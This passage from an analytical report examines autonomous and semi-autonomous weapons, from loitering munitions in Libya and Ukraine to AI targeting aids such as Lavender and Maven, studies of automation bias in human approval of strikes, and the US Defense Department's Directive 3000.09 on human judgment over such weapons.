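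Jamming also makes Roorda's point of no return harder to locate. An operator may expect to watch the whole dive and call it off if a civilian appears, but lose the picture after two seconds when the enemy jams the link. An operator who cannot count on a working link should therefore treat the handover as the last chance to stop the attack.

In the third arrangement, the software has to recognise a kind of object as well as follow it. Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst, explains in *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, that the drone's computer compares the camera picture with examples loaded beforehand. Those examples amount to a target profile. If something matches, the operator sees it marked on the screen and accepts or rejects it. The approval does not show whether the operator examined the whole scene or only the marked spot.

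The fourth arrangement uses the same kind of profile without anyone to reject a match. The anti-radar Harpy has worked this way for decades, but far more civilian objects look like a military truck than like a radar transmitter. The earlier calculation about search areas therefore matters more for a drone that recognises targets by camera.

The degree of human control can change during a single flight. An operator may steer a drone by hand for 9 km and let it fly the last kilometre itself. The most important setting determines what the drone does if the link fails before anyone has picked a target. It may land, turn back, or start searching for a target by itself. If it searches, an operator who intended to approve every attack has launched an autonomous weapon, perhaps without meaning to.

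### What manufacturers advertise

Bode and Watts (2023), who had earlier catalogued air defence systems, examined 24 models of loitering munition in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*. At least 16 states had acquired these weapons. They gathered brochures, government statements, press reports and earlier catalogues, preferring material from manufacturers and defence ministries when it was available. For each model, they recorded what the software could reportedly do in flight and in targeting, and the operator's intended role. They also studied how such weapons were used in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

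All 24 weapons appeared to have some automatic navigation. Manufacturers said most had a person in the loop, and a majority reportedly had a "wave-off" function that let the operator abandon a strike. But sellers or commentators also said at least eight had software that recognises targets or objects. Bode and Watts conclude that some munitions in service appear to have a latent ability to find and strike targets without a person, which their owners may or may not use.

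A manufacturer that advertises recognition software and promises human approval may be telling the truth about both, since the third arrangement combines the two. A more worrying possibility is that only a setting separates the third arrangement from the fourth. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts told a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023 that officials at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade 300, had claimed that the technology for a fully autonomous mission with the weapon "pretty much exists today". The company says operators of the current model must approve each strike.

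Manufacturers sometimes call a munition "autonomous" even though a person chooses its target. Elbit Systems, an Israeli manufacturer, called its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" in the same sentence in which it said that an operator designates the targets. The Polish manufacturer of the Warmate advertised a "fully autonomous attack mode" that uses video tracking against a selected target. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist whom Bode and Watts quote, says that the autonomy such companies promote often amounts to flight corrections on the way to a target that a person identified.

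Bode and Watts acknowledge that they could not verify how armed forces use the weapons, but some of their claims still go further than their data. They attribute a latent capability to "some" munitions in one place, to "many" in another, and to the munitions they examined in general in their summary of findings. The count of eight best supports "some", and at least one of the eight, the South Korean Devil Killer, never reached serial production. Bode and Watts selected the models partly for their use in combat, so the proportion cannot be generalized to all loitering munitions.

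They also report that 14 models have target profiles for attacking people, but the detailed findings show that this is the number able to carry a fragmentation warhead. The ability to carry one does not show that a model's software can recognise a person. Such a warhead does make a munition more dangerous to people, which matters especially because manufacturers advertise 18 of the 24 models for use in towns and cities.

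In Bode and Watts's argument about area, too, the size of the danger depends on the operator's role, which their catalogue could not establish. Models designed against vehicles and people can fly up to 50 km, and a circle with that radius covers about 7,850 square kilometres. Anything in that circle might become a target if the munition selects for itself, but an operator who approves a specific vehicle limits the attack to that vehicle. Bode and Watts published the study in collaboration with Article 36 and call for a treaty that would preserve direct human assessment of each target.

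### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a drone attacked people on its own comes from the civil war in Libya. The Turkish-backed Government of National Accord was fighting the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. Its equipment included the Kargu-2, a 7 kg Turkish quadcopter that can fly for about half an hour and dive onto a target up to 10 km away.

In March 2021, a panel of experts reporting to the UN Security Council described the fighting in Libya. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook, reproduces the main paragraphs. According to the panel, the government's forces pursued Haftar's convoys and retreating troops and attacked them from a distance with armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems". The panel named the Kargu-2 as an example of these systems and also mentioned other loitering munitions.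 The panel added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

News organisations reported this as possibly the first time a machine had hunted people by itself, but the panel's wording supports a much weaker claim. The word "or" leaves open whether a remotely piloted aircraft or a loitering munition carried out any given attack. A munition that needs no data link could be searching for targets, following a target that an operator has picked, or flying to coordinates that somebody entered. The maker, STM, had advertised flight to set coordinates for the Kargu-2 in 2018. The word "find" suggests a search, but the panel describes no specific strike in these paragraphs that would show whether one took place.

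The paragraphs also do not show that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The panel's phrase "significant casualties" refers to Pantsir air defence systems, though The Verge took it to mean Haftar's forces. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer, pointed out that missiles and howitzers were firing in the same battle, so it is hard to attribute deaths to one weapon. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute, likewise finds that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed people. Bode and Watts add that the panel did not explicitly say whether the drones were in autonomous or manual mode.

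STM's statements don't settle whether anyone used the drone's autonomous mode. Before the panel reported, the company had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and showed the drone detecting and striking a parked pick-up truck. Afterwards it said that operators carried out every strike and that autonomy was only for navigation. Its chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button", although he also said its software could tell people, animals and vehicles apart. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed its language rather than the drone. That is plausible and weakens the company's denial, but a misleading brochure would not prove that anyone used the autonomous mode.

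The panel gave reason to think that one side had munitions able to complete an attack without a link to the operator. Analysts disagree about how much more to infer. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the panel "heavily implies" that machine learning selected the targets, while McDonald accepted only that somebody could use the Kargu-2 that way.

### Ukraine and Russia

Drones now carry out most attacks in Ukraine. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, puts their share at over 95% of strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The figure covers all drones, including those that people steer all the way to the target, so it does not show how much of the work software does.

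At the start of 2025, the first arrangement was still by far the most common. According to CSIS, Ukraine had built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and had begun to buy 10,000 with AI features, equal to about 0.5% of that number. The share in use may have been higher because units can attach a module to an ordinary FPV drone. A speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* describes such a module as a chip, sometimes with a camera, that adds navigation and guidance over the last stretch of the flight.

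During 2025, terminal guidance spread along the front. *Ukranian Drones*, a reposted press feature, reports that drones with new autonomous features had come into daily combat use. It describes one strike in Borysivka in which a semi-autonomous drone called the Bumblebee hit a building that human-piloted drones had missed. It was unclear whether the strike hurt any Russian soldiers. The manufacturer had counted more than 1,000 Bumblebee combat flights by that spring, but this figure does not show how many drones reached their targets or how often the software completed the attack.

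In the second half of 2026, one expert told UNN that software for recognising and selecting targets appears in nearly every video Ukrainian units publish of long-range strikes on Russian supplies. If he is right, the second and third arrangements have become normal for such strikes. But units choose which strikes to publish, and they have reason to prefer those that show new equipment.

The evidence on the fourth arrangement conflicts. A 2025 CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar, who had advised the Ukrainian government, says that people still made the decisions to engage and that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. In Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, she likewise says that "killer robots" were not yet deployed in Ukraine. But *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites press reports from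 2023 and 2024 that Ukraine used loitering munitions that released force without human approval in the terminal stage. In 2022, a Ukrainian officer, Yaroslav Honchar, had said that the army already conducted fully robotic operations without human intervention.

Some of this conflict may come from how the terms are used. Terminal guidance also involves no human approval in the last seconds, even though a person picked the target. Ukraine had no legal or official definition of an autonomous weapon in 2025, and its forces often called any uncrewed system autonomous. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, they attacked Russian positions without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones that people steered from a distance. An operation can therefore be fully robotic in Honchar's sense while people control every shot, though his statement is too brief to show whether he meant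 that.

The most quoted success rates come from CSIS. It reports that autonomous navigation, in which it includes the last approach to the target, raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Units could often achieve their aim with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

These figures are rough and do not quite agree with each other. A unit that needs eight or nine drones on average for one success has a success rate of about 12%, so a rise to 75% would be a sixfold improvement. CSIS puts the improvement at three to four times, which fits only a starting rate near 20%. The paper draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, many of whom want the technology to succeed, and its summary does not give the number of flights behind the percentages. A large improvement is believable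 because so many hand-flown drones are lost to jamming or inexperience, but a commander should not plan on exactly 75%.

Success here also means that the drone arrived within what Ukrainian forces consider a "reasonable radius" of the target. The percentage does not show whether it was the right target. If an operator has mistaken a civilian van for a military one, terminal guidance makes the drone more likely to hit it. A unit that needs one drone instead of eight also sees the van fewer times before hitting it.

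CSIS is more cautious about target recognition. Its summary says the software can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, if developers keep updating it. Later in the paper, CSIS says that AI still struggles to track camouflaged and fast-moving targets, and that sensors can fail in bad weather. Both accounts may be true of different products, but the discrepancy is a reason not to assume that every drone matches the best reported result.

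Less is certain about Russia. *Ukraine Drone Brief*, a newsletter on Ukrainian arms, relays a report that Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with autonomously guided drones, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator (Kryzhanivska, 2026). They reportedly run on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. The newsletter also quotes Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst, who says that Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours, partly to calibrate their optical guidance.

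Nobody has independently confirmed these claims in the newsletter, and they come from the side under attack. They also concern two different abilities, navigation and target selection. A drone that navigates to Kyiv by camera when satellite navigation fails may be heading for coordinates that a person chose. Even if some designs can select their own targets, the drones over Kyiv on 2 December may not have done so. If they did, they were searching a city of millions for something that matched a stored picture, and such a city is about the worst setting for a fourth-arrangement weapon.

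Both countries appear to want more autonomy. Fedorov has called for an "Army of Robots". Ukrainian officials told CSIS that they hoped to automate everything from gathering intelligence to following a target, leaving people only the decision to engage. By early 2025, Ukraine had run only small experiments with swarms, in which drones share information and divide targets among themselves.

Armed forces still have practical safety reasons to keep the operator. An expert interviewed by UNN did not expect operators to be fully replaced in the short or medium term. He warned that a drone sent 200 km alone could develop an error on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians. He thought an operator should first guide the drone to the target area, and only then might it search by itself. This would limit the search area but still allow the fourth arrangement at the end of the flight.

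### Why footage and wreckage rarely settle the question

The last three arrangements can use the same drone, camera and chip. They differ in who or what chose the target, which is almost impossible to tell from the outside. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge.

If footage from the attacking drone shows a box around a vehicle, software was tracking the vehicle, but an operator may have drawn the box, or the software may have drawn it and an operator accepted it. If the video continues smoothly to impact, the link may have worked throughout, or the drone may have recorded the flight for later. Footage from a second drone usually shows even less. Viewers of the Bumblebee's strike could see it hit a wall, but not what its operator had done beforehand.

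Wreckage can show what a drone was able to do, if enough of it survives the explosion. A processor and a camera suggest some onboard guidance. A radio receiver shows that an operator could have sent commands, but not that anyone did. A missing receiver is more informative because it rules out steering by radio, but a person may still have entered coordinates before launch or steered the drone through a fibre-optic cable. Reading the software would help most, but manufacturers try to prevent this. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies encrypt their software so that Russia cannot copy it. The encryption also obstructs independent investigators.

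Observers also can't rely on what manufacturers and armies say about a weapon's autonomy. A manufacturer gains from exaggerating autonomy to customers and playing it down before the UN, and an army may have the same two audiences. Watts told the parliamentary inquiry that researchers generally cannot determine from open sources whether a munition is an autonomous weapon, because they cannot verify the operator's role in authorising a strike.

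The most useful evidence would be records from the drone and the operator's control station. They could show when the link worked, when somebody marked or approved a target, and which settings applied if contact failed. The force that made the attack usually holds those records, and an outsider would need some assurance that nobody had altered them. Watts suggests a more modest step, which is for Britain to publish descriptions of how people and software share the work in its weapons. The United States once gave diplomats in Geneva a similar explanation of C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. Such descriptions would show what operators are supposed to do, but not what an operator did in a particular attack.

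## Does a person who must approve an attack control it?

Officers in a headquarters may have to approve attacks on buildings or people that a computer has picked out, as a drone operator may when software marks the targets. They control an attack only if they would refuse to approve a badly chosen target.

### What real approval needs

The person who must approve an attack needs enough time to examine the proposal. A few seconds may be enough to see that a picture shows an ambulance, but not to find out who lives in a house.

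Reviewers also need information that did not come from the machine. Suppose software links a man to an armed group through his phone, and the reviewer's screen shows only the phone's records. Even a careful reviewer will find the same link and won't discover that the man bought the phone second-hand last week. Bode points out that the output of such systems lacks the context that people normally use to understand others' behaviour.

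They must also know the machine's typical errors, as the Patriot crews of 2003 did not.

The last condition is freedom to refuse. An officer who must justify every refusal but no approvals, or who must meet a daily quota of targets, has an incentive to approve. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, add that a military's procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The commanders who wrote the procedures would then be at fault, and training reviewers to be more sceptical would not fix the problem.

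Automation bias can weaken approval even when all four conditions are met. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, by rejecting a machine's advice when they have good reason to accept it.

### Missiles, aircraft and a robot adviser

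When the US Navy was developing a Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight, it expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike. An operator would have to choose quickly which of them to send to a new target. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should recommend the missile.

Sixty-four engineering students trained for about an hour and a half, then each worked through two scenarios on paper. A table showed which missiles could reach a new target and how long the student had to decide. In one scenario, the table also used symbols to show an algorithm's ranking of three candidate missiles. For half of the students, the top-ranked missile was the wrong choice because of a piece of intelligence that the students had but the algorithm could not take into account.

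The ranking made the students significantly faster, but it did not make them significantly more accurate overall. They made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). They took no longer to decide when it conflicted with the intelligence, which suggests that many did not stop to resolve the conflict. Cummings and Guerlain dropped the ranking from their next prototype. The computer would still find every missile that could reach the target, but the operator would choose among them unaided.

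The accuracy result is less secure than the speed result. Cummings and Guerlain used a test designed for paired answers, but different students seem to have received the right and wrong rankings. The students were also choosing a missile for a target that somebody else had approved, so the experiment did not test whether they would have refused to attack.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, which they could accept or ignore. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in training, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

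Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the chance of changing it was 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for people with some background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

The curve is plausible, but it shows how often people changed their answers, including from wrong to right. Most participants were also poor at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, where guessing would give 2.5. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice, so a change of mind doesn't by itself show bias.

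In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had shown. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. Before the first of twelve rounds, they were reminded that mistakes would kill children.

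| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or hold back that went against the first answer, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot disagreed with the online participants, their final answers were right less than half the time. Most of their first answers were right, and the robot disagreed at random, so it mostly disputed right answers. Its appearance made little difference. People changed 65.1% of the disputed answers even when the robot was a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box.

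Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but changing an answer may have been reasonable. Participants felt only about 55% sure of their first answers, the robot had introduced itself as fallible but programmed to process images, and nobody told them how often they or the robot had been right. The experiment shows how readily people defer to a machine when they cannot check its answers. That is still relevant to war, since officers who approve a strike may never learn whether the people killed were fighters.

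### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. They describe the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the answer from the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 3.9% of rounds with such advice, and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. When only the rounds with wrong advice are counted, and differences such as age and sex are adjusted for, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians. The cadets also changed their answers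 nearly twice as often when they had heard that the adviser was well tested, but this made little difference to the matched civilians.

Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's teaching about AI and combat decisions helped the cadets, though they say they cannot prove it. Other differences could also explain the gap between cadets and civilians. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, so the cadets needed advice less. The civilians had also answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but neither factor predicted mistakes within the sample. If knowledge of AI protected the cadets, participants who knew more about AI should have made fewer mistakes.

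They also report that cadets and civilians showed algorithm aversion in about 44% and 45% of rounds. These figures are hard to accept as measures of distrust. The advice was right in only about half of the rounds, so participants would have had to reject nearly nine-tenths of the correct advice. The count appears to include people who kept their answer because it already matched the advice.

Studies that ask people about their trust in a machine can be more reassuring. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military dilemmas, participants who received a robot's advice often doubted its moral judgement, and none described following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But the participants were describing their own reasoning, and the advice was about right and wrong. People might be more willing to believe a machine about what a picture shows.

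### How far do simulated tasks carry over to war?

Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble military procedure and that they designed it to make the stakes feel serious. No participant in any of these experiments could kill anyone, lose a career or disobey a commander. Officers who approve real strikes may be more careful because of these possible consequences, or they may be more hurried and tired. Bode cites research finding that automation bias grows under the pressure and stress typical of war.

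The tools in these experiments also erred much more often than a useful military tool would. The aircraft adviser was wrong about half the time. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A tool that is right nine times in ten may therefore make its users less watchful than these experiments suggest.

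The order of the decisions also matters. Participants in the aircraft and robot experiments gave their own answer before they heard the machine's. An officer with a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first and may never form a separate view. The experiments show that a human decision made after the machine's advice is not automatically an independent check, but we cannot use their percentages to predict how many errors that officer would catch.

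### Lavender and the Gospel

Militaries use the term "decision support system" for software that helps staff make decisions. Bode distinguishes between systems that organise data, systems that predict and systems that recommend an action. A single program may do all three, so its owner can truthfully describe it as a database while its users treat it as a source of targets.

Whether a person who must approve an attack controls it is part of the dispute over two Israeli systems used in Gaza, the Gospel and Lavender. According to press reports, the Gospel mainly proposes buildings as targets and Lavender proposes people. Early reports alleged that officers had only seconds to decide on a strike after Lavender produced a name, and that the military used the names knowing that some were wrong. The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants and said that such systems are tools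 for analysts, who must examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues think the claim about seconds was probably mistaken. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. They say this in a footnote and treat the controversy as outside the scope of their paper, so they are judging the reporting and did not audit the system. Both explanations could be true, since commanders can accept weak evidence and also allow little time to check it.

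If the second explanation is right, the most important human decision came before any reviewer saw a name. When a program estimates how likely someone is to belong to an armed group, a person must decide how high that estimate has to be for the name to go on the target list. A lower threshold produces more names and, usually, a larger share of wrong ones. The officer who reviews the names may have no say in setting the threshold.

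### The war with Iran and the Minab school

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and combines image recognition with other data. According to Kahn and colleagues, about 20 people in a US Army corps used it before 2026 to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of those 2,000 would not have been checking targets, but a smaller staff still has fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

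US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war with Iran. It brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period. Bloomberg reports that the AI company Anthropic also supplied tools for the operations, and fell out with the Pentagon after insisting that people make the final decision to use force. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

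Even if that statement is entirely accurate, it does not establish how much checking the commanders did. Faster information may give them more time to think, or the headquarters may use the time saved to attack more targets. The number of targets attacked is not enough to determine which happened.

One strike in the war killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, an Iranian city. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Pentagon announced an investigation a few weeks before it revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. Bloomberg reports no findings from it and does not attribute the strike to AI.

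A school beside a base could be hit because of an old map, a wrong coordinate, a weapon that missed or a commander who misjudged the danger to people nearby. Any of these could happen with or without software. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation might help fix targeting problems, for instance by comparing a proposed target with public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anything odd for a person to examine. This would give the reviewer information from outside the military's own files.

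### What a quick review lets through

An invented example shows how much depends on the reviewers. Software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 10% are wrong, and reviewers catch 30% of the errors. If N is the number of proposals, e the share that are wrong and c the share of errors caught, the number of wrong approvals is

N × e × (1 − c) = 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 70.

One reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each proposal finishes all 1,000 in about five and a half hours. If each review took ten minutes, the military would need 30 reviewers to finish in the same time.

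The value of catching 30% of the errors depends on how many correct proposals the reviewers also refuse. If they refuse none of the 900 correct proposals, they approve 970 targets, of which 7.2% are wrong. If they also refuse 30% of the correct ones, they approve 700 targets, of which 10% are wrong. That is the same share as before the review, so refusing 30% of the proposals at random would do equally well.

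The threshold for listing a target can matter more than the review. Suppose a commander accepts weaker evidence, the list grows from 1,000 names to 2,000, and 30% of the additional names are wrong. The list now contains 400 errors instead of 100, and reviewers who catch 30% of them approve 280 wrong targets instead of 70. To bring that number back to 70, they would have to catch more than 82% of the errors while checking twice as many names.

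Any military that uses such software could measure the inputs, though some of the measurements would be slow and expensive.

| Input | Value in the example | How a military could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that are wrong | 10% | Investigate a random sample, using sources that the software did not have |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 30% | Mix known errors into the queue and count the refusals |
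| Correct proposals that reviewers refuse | 0% at first | Investigate a random sample of refusals |
| Time per proposal | 20 seconds | Read the logs, including which files the reviewer opened |
| People harmed by each wrong approval | Left out | Investigate strikes on the ground |

Neither Kahn and colleagues nor Bloomberg gives any of these values for Maven in Iran. Even the first value depends on how a headquarters defines a correct proposal, because some may count proposing a man who cooks for an armed group as an error while others may not.

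### Do the remedies work?

The evidence that training helps is encouraging but indirect. The cadets did better than the civilians. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Kahn works, recommends qualification standards so that users understand a system's limits. But it also finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. And if Horowitz and Kahn's curve is right, a short introductory course could make people who knew nothing about AI trust it too much.

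More time helps a reviewer only when there is something to examine. Holbrook's participants could look at the returning image for as long as they liked, but without its symbol they could not tell from the image whether the robot was right. The strike cell in Kabul watched a car for eight hours and still misread what it saw. Extra time would help more if the reviewer used it to ask a different source, such as an analyst who knows the neighbourhood.

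Kahn and colleagues cite research that a machine's explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are oversimplified or take a lot of effort to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that work best make the user check the output independently. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, a task very different from targeting. In the robot experiments, participants had also committed to an answer before hearing the robot's, and most of the time they still deferred to the robot.

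Designers can also withhold the recommendation, as Cummings and Guerlain did. They cite a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Accurate advice helped them, but pilots who received wrong advice did worse than those who received none. Sarter and Schroeder therefore preferred displays that show the situation without recommending an action, unless the advice is perfectly reliable. Withholding recommendations gives up much of the speed that militaries buy such systems for.

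Adding a second reviewer may be the simplest remedy, though Kahn and colleagues leave experiments with teams to future research. In the example above, a second reviewer who worked independently and also caught 30% of errors would reduce the 70 wrong approvals to 49. Now suppose that 60 of the original 100 errors cannot be detected from the file, perhaps because the address in it is out of date. The first reviewer then caught 30 of the 40 detectable errors, or 75%. A second reviewer with the same file and the same skill would catch 75% of the remaining ten, leaving about 63 wrong approvals. A different source of information would then help more than a second person reading the same file.

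### When human approval makes results worse

In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that having a person in the loop sometimes lowers safety. Her examples are defences that must react faster than people can, and large groups of drones that change their behaviour as they share data. If tests show that such a system makes fewer mistakes without a person, she argues, nobody can justify keeping one there for safety.

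People sometimes override a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues count the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion because its crew disregarded accurate data. In the approval example, reviewers who refused correct proposals more often than wrong ones would raise the share of errors among the targets they approved. If a ship is under attack, wrongly refusing a proposal can also get its crew killed.

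Davidovic's second argument concerns how developers test these systems. She imagines software that recognises military targets better than people do, and test staff who keep distrusting it when something that looks like a school bus is next to the target. The developers find that the staff perform better when the screen leaves out the misleading object, so they remove it. This makes the system more accurate in tests, and a person still approves every target, but the developers have arranged the screen so that the person will agree.

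The example also shows a weakness in judging a system by test results alone. The object on the test range only looked like a school bus, but in a war it might be one, and the reviewer would no longer see it. Without human doubts, a system may perform better on the cases its developers thought of but worse on the others, where a reviewer is most useful.

Davidovic accepts that a person should confirm each target wherever that works better, and she wants people to exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test a weapon and set the limits of a mission. She sees no moral difference between choosing one target and defining a group of targets if the information is equally good. In practice it rarely is, because a reviewer at the time of the strike may be able to find out who is standing beside the target.

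Her argument is therefore much stronger for a ship's defences against fast missiles than for a list of people proposed as targets, since an attack on a house can often wait an hour while somebody finds out who is inside.

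## What do armed forces' own rules require?

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive treats a ship's missile defences more leniently than most other autonomous weapons, much as Davidovic does, but it does not require a person to approve every attack by either kind of weapon. Other governments have published shorter statements, and they disagree about whether people must be able to intervene during an attack or can exercise enough control beforehand.

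### Three categories of weapon

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software can find and track possible targets, show them to the operator, time the shot and steer the weapon, as long as the operator decides what to attack. A specific target group is a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, so an operator who sends a weapon to hit any tank of a certain model has not selected a target in the directive's sense.

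Autonomous weapons select their own targets. With the operator-supervised type, a person can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

Some semi-autonomous weapons cannot be supervised after launch. Under the directive, a homing missile that finds its target in flight is semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that its seeker will detect only the selected target. The Harpoon that hit the Jagvivek instead of an old hull would probably qualify, and the directive's term for that accident would be "unintended engagement".

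Three weapons from earlier sections would fall into the categories as follows. (The Harpy is Israeli, so its row shows how the Pentagon would have to treat a similar American weapon.)

| System | Who or what selects the individual target | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with terminal guidance | Operator, on video | Semi-autonomous | Not needed, unless the drone also has a mode for selecting its own targets |
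| Phalanx in automatic mode | The gun's computer, while the crew watch | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not needed when it defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles |
| Harpy | The munition, within its search area | Autonomous | Needed before development and again before fielding |

Because the first category depends on what a weapon is for, two identical drones could be classified differently. Just Security reports that American forces field some weapons as semi-autonomous that are capable of fully autonomous attack, with only doctrine to restrict them. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify such a weapon for autonomous attack without specific approval. But outsiders would struggle to check whether commanders obeyed, for the same reasons that made the Kargu-2's role in Libya hard to establish.

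### What the directive leaves out

The directive doesn't apply to mines, unguided munitions, unarmed platforms or missiles that an operator guides by laser or wire. It therefore covers a Reaper's autonomous functions but not the laser-guided Hellfire missiles it fires. That exception makes some sense, since a person steers the Hellfire until impact. The exception for mines is stranger, because the ICRC counts them as autonomous weapons.

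Cyber capabilities are also exempt. Michael Horowitz, who in 2023 ran the Pentagon office responsible for the rules and later co-wrote the studies of automation bias, told DefenseScoop that other policies already governed cyber capabilities.

The directive's most relevant exclusion for the previous section is the one for systems that are not weapons. It seems to cover software such as Maven, which helps staff find targets but does not fire at them. If an officer approves one of Maven's proposals after a glance, and a pilot then bombs the building, the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. The directive has no test for how carefully that person looked. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, identifies a regulatory gap for AI in target development. He wants the Pentagon to apply one standard of human control from developing a target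 to attacking it.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let the commanders and operators who use them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The glossary defines terms such as "target selection" and "operating state", but not this phrase. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, it means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it.

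A commander can therefore exercise the required judgment before launch. The directive does not require a human to approve each attack. That requirement would in effect ban every weapon the directive classes as autonomous, yet the directive sets out how officials can approve such weapons.

Several more specific rules support the central one. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. Its controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the weapon will take by itself. Such controls might have helped the Patriot director in 2003, who ordered launchers to be made ready without realising that one would then fire.

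The armed services must also test weapons against an enemy who adapts and certify that operators have enough training to exercise judgment. Under the directive, officials should reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, but they decide what is acceptable. The Army had earlier required "positive human control" but still put undertrained Patriot crews at the console.

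### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

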